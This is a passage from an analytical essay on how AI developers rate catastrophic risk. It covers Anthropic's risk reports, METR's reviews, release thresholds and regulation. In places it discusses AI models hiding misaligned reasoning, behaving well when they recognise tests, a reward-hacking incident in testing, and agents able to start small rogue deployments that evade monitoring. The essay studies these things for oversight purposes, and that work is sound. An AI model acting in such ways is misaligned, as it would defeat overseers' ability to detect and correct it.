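But the increase is more than a precaution. Anthropic defines risk as expected harm, so doubt about the argument is part of the risk. The total can therefore rise several-fold as confidence falls, even if the argument has not changed.

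Mowshowitz also objects that the overall risk cannot be "very low" when Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", because a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz accepts that the overall risk is at least low and would lean towards "medium", but notes that these words have no strict definitions. Anthropic and Mowshowitz might therefore disagree about the probability of catastrophe, or only about what to call it.

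Anthropic has also raised its February risk rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms where contractors chat with models to provide feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the February assessment had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

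The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It was more concerned that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps of this kind exist. That is a sound reason to revise a rating, because a safety argument can be correct about every system it covers and still omit one, and finding one omission is evidence that the search may have missed others.

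### METR's reviews

METR has tested Anthropic's method by reviewing several of these reports and checking whether an outsider with the same evidence, and sometimes more, would reach the same rating.

The first concerned the 2025 pilot report on Opus 4 and 4.1, in which Anthropic (2025) went through possible pathways to harm and stated how much reassurance came from the model's general capabilities, its goals and values, Anthropic's ability to detect misbehaviour, and factors specific to each pathway. The reassurance was strong for pathways that required long, reliable and undetected action, and weaker for those where a single action could cause harm.

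In October 2025 METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low, but disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought this did not rule out hidden simple reasoning about misaligned goals or about being tested. It also thought the model might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities and partly because of experience with earlier models. The same concern applies to Claim 1 in the August 2026 argument, and the newer models are more capable.

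In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR similarly agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, while finding several supporting claims weak. It mainly doubted the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour found elsewhere, so it might have missed more. METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

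The incident Anthropic found in August happened in January, before that review, and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It occurred in a test, not in public use, so it does not contradict METR's statement. But it weakens the inference that no incidents occurred because none were known.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, was more critical. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because its sample was small, its questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed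 up research before fully automating it.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. This can matter in a small survey. If nine of ten people answer "no" and the tenth does not answer, reporting ten negative answers hides the fact that the tenth person might have answered "yes".

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's rating of "very low" on the report's evidence alone. But it accepted the rating because its own evaluations had since indicated that the model could not automate R&D in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. When an outside reviewer agrees with a rating for reasons other than the report's, that agreement only weakly supports the report's method.

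### A threshold near an even chance

METR's November 2026 review shows how a verbal summary can hide how close a judgment was. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions of the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic treats this threshold as an early warning, well before the extreme acceleration it fears most.

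In its public August report, Anthropic described AI's speed-up of its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

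If the best estimate is 1.97 and the error could be large in either direction, the chance that the true value is above 2 is close to half. "Not yet by a factor of 2" reduces this near-even chance to a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The two judgments are compatible because a model can trigger an early warning without being able to cause a catastrophe.

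Anthropic's indicators also differed on how much Model 2 had improved over Mythos 5. On a general capability index, Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead. On CoBench, a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic associates a score of 85% with a model that could fully replace its research staff. The index alone suggests a minor improvement, but the CoBench result suggests a substantial one in the work that this threat concerns.

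A separate METR assessment examined Anthropic's progress up to October. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the assessment found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3), and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Cotra concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The company had said in a securities filing from early November, which Cotra quotes, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

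### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, starts from METR's own investigation rather than a developer's argument. METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared private information about capabilities, monitoring and the pace of progress.

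METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could carry out), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). These closely match the capability, propensity and safeguard tests that developers run before a release. A rogue deployment needs all three, so strong evidence that any one is missing is enough for reassurance, and the three results should not simply be averaged.

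METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. This is more informative than "low" because it distinguishes what agents could plausibly do from what they couldn't, and identifies what they lacked. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, which could make the conclusion outdated.

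Anthropic's August argument relies on different evidence. It relies partly on a lack of raw capability, but the lowest rating in the table is for the probability that pervasive misalignment exists, which is mainly a question of motive. Evidence about motive is more vulnerable to evaluation awareness than evidence about capability, because a model can more easily appear well behaved than appear capable. As models improve, developers can rely less on a lack of capability, so their ratings will depend more on evidence about motive and on safeguards.

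### When failure to rule out a danger decides

OpenAI gives a different kind of answer when deciding whether a model may have a dangerous capability. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reasoned similarly about biology and, as a precaution, treated Astra as able to help novices.

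Under this approach, protections apply unless there is a convincing demonstration that a model is safe, so the tests do not have to show that it is dangerous. Weak tests therefore lead to more caution, whereas in an argument for a "low" rating, weak tests that find nothing can look reassuring. How evaluators combine results also matters less, since one credible warning can override several good scores. However, the approach produces more false alarms, and someone must still judge what counts as ruling out a danger. A developer under commercial pressure could lower that standard without changing any published threshold.

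The approach also works less well for propensity than for capability. Developers can rule out a capability if a model fails even with thorough elicitation, but no practical number of tests can rule out misalignment if the model might recognise that it is being tested.

### What an outside reviewer can add

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's safety policy by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside review is the obvious remedy, but how much it adds depends on what reviewers can see, what they can publish, and whether they check the developer's claims or make their own assessment.

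Reviewers have worked under very different terms:

| Review | Evidence available to METR | Anthropic's or the companies' control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning and private information from four companies | Companies could redact private information or withdraw silently, but could not veto the final report |
| Mythos 5.1 before release, September 2026 | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests of METR's own | Anthropic could review and edit the text |
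| August report on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive private data | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days to run its own tests. If those scores shared a fault, METR's conclusion would share it too, so the review could add much less than its independence suggests. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) has the same limit because it drew only on the internal report. Such a review can identify faulty inferences but is unlikely to reveal evidence that the developer overlooked.

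Greater access helps with that. Reviewers who read the survey data could see the missing answer, and Anthropic discovered the fourth hacking incident because it was assembling transcripts for METR. Apollo Research proposes embedding evaluators inside companies so they can examine models during development as well as at the end.

But the public may not see the evidence a reviewer sees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. Brinsa objects that the public received the verdict without the evidence. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much of the conclusion they are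 taking on trust.

A trusted reviewer can examine evidence that others cannot see. This is more useful when the question is factual, such as whether a company ran a test or how many people answered a survey, than when the main difficulty is interpretation. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it. A second expert might reach a different conclusion from the same data, but redaction prevents anyone else from trying. When evidence is this hard to interpret, publishing it would serve readers better than having a reviewer verify a claim about it.

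Reviewers also depend on the companies that give them access. METR acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that it offered the silent exit partly because its work relies on good relationships with companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each choice is understandable, but a silent exit is a form of selective reporting. If a company with alarming results had withdrawn, the published report would have looked more reassuring, and readers would not have known why.

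One safeguard is to let someone other than the company's management choose the reviewer. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports since April 2026 and approves the choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report when Anthropic published it. The report did contain a review by Claude, which included the concern that training might have taught models to do well on the alignment assessment. The criticism was useful, but a model from the family under assessment is likely to share some of that family's blind spots.

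### How often the ratings have been right

None of the models that Anthropic rated "very low" or "low" is known to have caused a catastrophe, but this is almost no evidence that the ratings were accurate. If each of the five misalignment ratings had covered a separate period with a 10% chance of catastrophe, all five would still have passed safely 59% of the time. At 95% confidence, five safe periods rule out only a chance above 45% per period. A developer would need hundreds of comparable periods without a catastrophe to show that its "very low" meant less than 1%.

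The available record of revisions and reviews is mixed. METR agreed with most of Anthropic's conclusions, but the revisions that came from new evidence went towards greater risk. The misalignment rating rose, and the February rating for chemical and biological weapons was too low. Anthropic also said that it might imminently meet the acceleration threshold, less than three months after saying it had not reached a factor of two. Faster progress since July may explain part of this last change, and Model 2 was new in August, but neither explains the February correction, which concerned a past period.

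If ratings fully reflected what the company knew, new evidence should lower them about as often as it raises them, after allowing for more capable models. Three cases are too few to establish a bias, and a company that looks for its own mistakes will find more of them than one that doesn't. The upward direction of these cases is still a reason to be somewhat suspicious of a "very low" rating, particularly when the company has searched only briefly for systems it omitted.

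Developers could build a better record by testing individual parts of the argument, where failures are more common and less harmful. A METR employee has already attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic knew about. Anthropic could state in advance the probability that a monitor will catch a planted attempt at sabotage, that an audit will find an unmonitored platform, or that public use will reveal misbehaviour the alignment assessment missed. After a year, readers could compare those probabilities with what happened. The comparison would show whether the people who wrote "likely to be mitigated" tend to be right about the safeguards they know best, but it would not show how likely a catastrophe is.

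## From a risk estimate to deploying, restricting or holding

Even an accurate risk estimate is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because the decision also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. The same doctor wants to be almost certain that a patient has cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is highly toxic. Two developers could likewise agree on the probability that a model is dangerous and still reasonably make different decisions.

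### The probability at which the decision changes

Suppose a developer can either deploy a model or hold it back. Holding back a safe model causes a loss of *B*, mainly its missed benefits, and deploying a dangerous one causes a loss of *L*. The other two outcomes cause no loss. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, then

expected loss from deploying = *p* × *L*

expected loss from holding = (1 − *p*) × *B*

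Deploying has the lower expected loss when *p* × *L* is less than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which rearranges to

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If *L* is fifty times *B*, the developer should deploy only if the probability of danger is below 1/51, or 1.96%.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine. *The threshold model revisited* explains their threshold model, in which a doctor compares the expected results of treating and not treating a patient who may have a disease. Holding back an AI model that may be dangerous is like treating that patient. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a decision to act or not.

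In the hypothetical example, a model with a 10% prior chance of being dangerous passes ten tests. If 10% of dangerous models share a blind spot that lets them pass every test, the probability of danger falls to 1.16%, and the developer should deploy. If 20% share it, the probability falls only to 2.23%, and the developer should hold. The table shows how the decision changes with the ratio of the two losses.

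| *L* divided by *B* | Deploy only below | Decision at 1.16% | Decision at 2.23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.76% | Deploy | Deploy |
| 50 | 1.96% | Deploy | Hold |
| 100 | 0.99% | Hold | Hold |

People who disagree about a release may therefore disagree about the evidence, the losses or both. If one person thinks the ratio is 20 and another thinks it is 100, learning whether the shared chance is 10% or 20% will not bring them to the same decision.

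### When another test is worth running

The value of information is how much a new result would reduce expected loss by allowing a better decision. A result that couldn't change the decision has no value in this sense, however accurate it is.

With a 20% shared chance, the probability of danger would stay at or above 2.17% no matter how many more tests of the same kind the model passed, and that is still above 1.96%. The developer would hold the model whether it passed or failed, so more of these tests would be a waste of money.

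Now suppose the developer can run one test of a different kind, which half of all dangerous models would fail whether or not they share the blind spot. A pass would lower the probability from 2.23% to 1.13%, and the developer could deploy. Without the test, the developer holds and expects to lose 0.98*B*. With it, the developer deploys unless the model fails, and the expected loss comes only from dangerous models that pass:

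2.23% × 0.5 × 50*B* = 0.56*B*

The test is therefore worth about 0.42*B*, and the developer should run it if it costs less than that, including the cost of delay. Its value depends on how well it detects dangerous models. If only 10% of dangerous models would fail it, a pass would leave a probability of 2.01%, so the developer would still hold and the test would be worth nothing.

When the shared chance is 10%, the developer would deploy without the different test, but the test still has value because a failure would reverse that decision. It is worth 0.29*B*, whereas unlimited further tests of the old kind would be worth at most 0.03*B*.

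*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a version of the medical model with two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, and treats without further tests above the upper one. If the different test costs 0.1*B*, the developer's thresholds are about 0.4% and 3.5%. Both 1.16% and 2.23% lie between them, so running the test first is the best decision in either case.

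A threshold can also determine how many runs a test needs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks an unsafe deployment is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one, the regulator would need at least 915 runs without a failure when the unsafe model fails 1% of the time, and 92,097 when it fails 0.01% of the time. If a safe model never failed, 459 runs would be enough in the 1% case. No number of runs is enough if the test cannot trigger the failure.

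### What the two losses leave out

The formula uses a single loss, *L*, for every dangerous model. This is an average over many possible outcomes, and rare ones can dominate it. Suppose most dangerous models cause a loss of 20*B*, but one in a hundred causes a loss of 10,000*B*. The average is about 120*B*, so the threshold is 0.8%, compared with 4.8% if the worst outcome were impossible. A developer who leaves out catastrophes because they are hard to estimate could set the threshold several times too high.

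Some people think no finite number can represent the loss from human extinction. If *L* is infinite, the threshold is zero, and the developer can never deploy a model that has any chance of causing extinction. But this rule gives no guidance if holding the model back could also lead to extinction, for example by allowing a less careful developer to take the lead. The developer would then have to compare the two probabilities.

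The person deciding may not bear the losses. If a developer counts all of *B* but only a tenth of the harm to others, its threshold rises from 1.96% to 16.7%. The people a model harms may also not be the users who benefit from it, and they may never have agreed to the risk. Adding up gains and losses treats this as acceptable whenever the total is favourable, and many people would reject that.

Finally, the harm from deployment depends on what would happen without it. If a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model, holding back prevents only part of the harm. If it prevents half, *L* is effectively 25*B*, the threshold is 3.8%, and a developer facing a 2.23% risk would deploy instead of holding. Several developers could reason this way and all release models that each would have held back if the others had too. Common rules could prevent this by changing what each developer expects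 its rivals to do.

### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis would use the threshold and argue about the numbers. Supporters of precaution object that evaluators do not know the probabilities well enough, and that some mistakes are much harder to correct than others, since a developer can later release a model it wrongly held back but cannot undo a catastrophe.

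The two approaches can lead to different decisions even with the same losses. Suppose the developer in the ten-pass example thinks the shared chance is equally likely to be 10% or 20%. A cost-benefit analyst would average the two, get a 1.69% probability of danger, and deploy because that is below the 1.96% threshold. Someone taking a precautionary approach might assume the less favourable 20%, get 2.23%, and hold.

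The precautionary approach has the advantage that the decision does not rest on a guess about the shared chance. However, some less favourable assumption is nearly always plausible, so a developer who kept looking for one would never release anything. The delay would also harm people who would have benefited from a medicine or a security tool, even if nobody could identify them.

Precaution therefore needs a limit. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, combines the two approaches. It endorses the precautionary principle for risks that available data cannot fully assess, but it has companies add a safety margin before deciding whether a risk is acceptable. In the example, the developer could average the two figures and deploy only if the result was below 0.98%, which is half the threshold.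 This margin would rule out deployment at 1.69%, but one good new test could still lower the probability enough to allow it.

### Restricting access and releasing in stages

A developer can often choose something between public release and holding. Suppose that access for vetted users only would provide 30% of a safe model's benefits but cause only 5% of a dangerous one's harm. At a 2.23% probability of danger, the expected losses are:

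| Decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Release to the public | 1.11*B* |
| Hold back | 0.98*B* |
| Release to vetted users | 0.74*B* |

On these assumptions, restricted access is the best choice when the probability of danger is between about 1.5% and 10.7%. At 1.16%, public release would still be better. Restriction helps because it removes more of the harm than of the benefit. If it reduced both to 30%, it would never be better than both public release and holding. Vetting users therefore protects much better against criminals than against a misaligned model, which could do harm while working for an honest user.

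Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is hard to reverse because anyone can copy them, remove safeguards and keep using the model after the developer has changed its mind. A developer that runs the model only on its own computers can withdraw it. If monitoring let the developer do so after a fifth of the harm had occurred, *L* would fall to 10*B* and the threshold would rise to 9.1%, while the threshold for releasing the weights would stay at 1.96%. A model could therefore be safe enough to offer as a service but not safe enough to release its weights.

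In a staged release, a developer gives access to more people as evidence accumulates. By the 3/*n* rule, a first stage of *n* uses without a harmful failure could still hide a failure rate of 3/*n*. Expanding to ten times as many uses could then cause up to

10*n* × 3/*n* = 30

harmful failures, whatever the size of the first stage. Doubling the number of uses at each stage would reduce this to six, but the release would take longer. For harms so severe that even one would be unacceptable, neither is good enough, and the developer needs other evidence before starting.

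The calculation also assumes that the developer notices failures and that later users resemble earlier ones. Vetted security professionals are unlikely to try what a criminal would, so a first stage with no observed failures may not predict what happens after public release.

### When to stop testing

Developers who can repeat a test need a stopping rule, or they may continue until they get the answer they want. Suppose a dangerous model passes a test 20% of the time, independently on each attempt. If the developer allows five attempts and counts only the best, the model has a 67% chance of passing. Repeated checks can also create false alarms. An evaluator who compares two equally safe models after each of five equal batches of runs, and stops at the first significant difference, has about a 14% chance of finding one instead of the intended 5%.

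Statisticians can correct for this by planning the checks and requiring stronger evidence at each one. Bayes' rule needs no such correction as long as the evaluator counts every result. The probability of danger after ten passes is the same whether the evaluator planned ten tests or stopped because the money ran out.

It is better to stop testing when no available test is worth its cost, and then take whichever decision has the lowest expected loss, which may be to restrict access, than to keep testing until the model fails or the probability of danger falls below the deployment threshold of 1.96%. With a 20% shared chance, the probability would never fall that low, so testing would never end for a model that kept passing.

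A developer that retrains a model after a failure should use fresh tests and count the earlier failure when estimating how likely the new version is to be dangerous. In a staged release, the developer can decide in advance which incidents would pause the rollout, since explaining away a warning becomes more tempting once many customers depend on the model.

### What the law requires

The European code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying obligations took effect in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026.

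Companies that sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks that the most capable models may create. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Companies must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If any of these is unacceptable, they must not proceed until they have reduced the risk and assessed it again. One possible safeguard the code lists is to expand access gradually.

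The code requires a safety margin that accounts for poor elicitation, safeguards that may fail, and how accurate similar assessments have been. A company whose earlier ratings proved too optimistic would therefore have a reason to use a larger margin. The company must also report the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. But the code does not set an acceptable probability of harm, so two companies could use very different thresholds and both comply.

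California's SB 53 leaves even more to the developer. As METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows, the law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It fines them up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own framework, so a company with vague commitments is harder to penalise. New York's RAISE Act will similarly require large developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

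*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. Legislators may entrench poor rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Whether the law is a good way to learn depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime and on whether legislators act on the evidence.

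### What companies have committed to

Companies' own frameworks could supply the numbers that the law leaves open, but they rarely do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

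None of the twelve expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a particular release was within the company's limits.

Commitments to halt deployment or development were also weak. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Stelling and colleagues assessed how binding such commitments were, and no company scored above 50%. xAI, for instance, wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. OpenAI and Anthropic included clauses that let them take competitors' weaker safeguards into account. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses tie safety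 to industry practice instead of to the actual risk.

A low score does not prove that a company manages risk badly, because the researchers assessed documents, not behaviour. Several companies have revised their frameworks since the assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the newer versions as fuller, but says they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) suggests that some of this vagueness arises because AI changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form.

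### A proposal for common thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum standards for all companies, each of which could choose to be stricter. For cyber risk, the lowest standard uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Models are tested with a budget of 100 million tokens, fixed software and a preset number of trials. A model would need stronger safeguards if its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero.

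GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten trials and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten, so both would have crossed the line. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.5 because of its own threshold. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though it had no formal cyber threshold. A company can therefore act cautiously without a threshold, but outsiders will then find it harder to predict what it will do next time.

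The proposed rule is stricter than it looks, because it requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, and with the exact method the researchers chose, one success is always enough. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would trigger the safeguards in 40% of assessments with ten trials and in 92% of those with fifty. Triggering on one success is reasonable for a capability test, because one real success shows that the model can do the task. But the number of trials must be fixed, since a company could otherwise avoid the threshold by running very few.

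Anterola and colleagues also estimate how much harm different kinds of access would cause. Under their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to global cybercrime losses. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require restrictions that cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, although the law applies it to a single incident, not a year's total.

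These numbers are very uncertain. The researchers supplied many of the assumptions themselves and left out any benefit from defenders using AI. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. But the harm from more skilled attackers alone would be about $18 billion, so they consider the conclusion about public access robust. They are much less sure about access for vetted users, because that depends on safeguards nobody has adequately measured.

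For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a workable threshold. For automated AI research, they propose a threshold of progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They chose this threshold to be compatible with the wording of those set by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They intend the cyber standard to trigger closer scrutiny, not to decide a release by itself.

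### Whether outside findings change decisions

A test can improve a decision only if someone would act on its result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. From 1,120 findings about leading models, Stephen Casper and three co-authors identified 179 that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public statement by the company that it had responded to the finding with a specific and proportionate step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access.

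Governments had not filled the gap. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings they could track, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure may include findings that companies acted on. A developer may fix a weakness privately, or train a new model that no longer has it, without crediting the people who found it. Reassuring outside results may also have influenced a release, but a study of adverse findings would miss them. The share of findings that led to action is therefore probably higher than 14%, but nobody outside the companies can establish how much higher.

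Developers also do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Some outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped assess.

The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing the problems and verifying the fixes, like those in the food, drug, energy, transportation and finance industries. Developers could begin by stating, before an outside test, which results would lead them to delay or restrict a release. If no result would lead them to do either, the test might still inform the public, but it would not help with the release decision.
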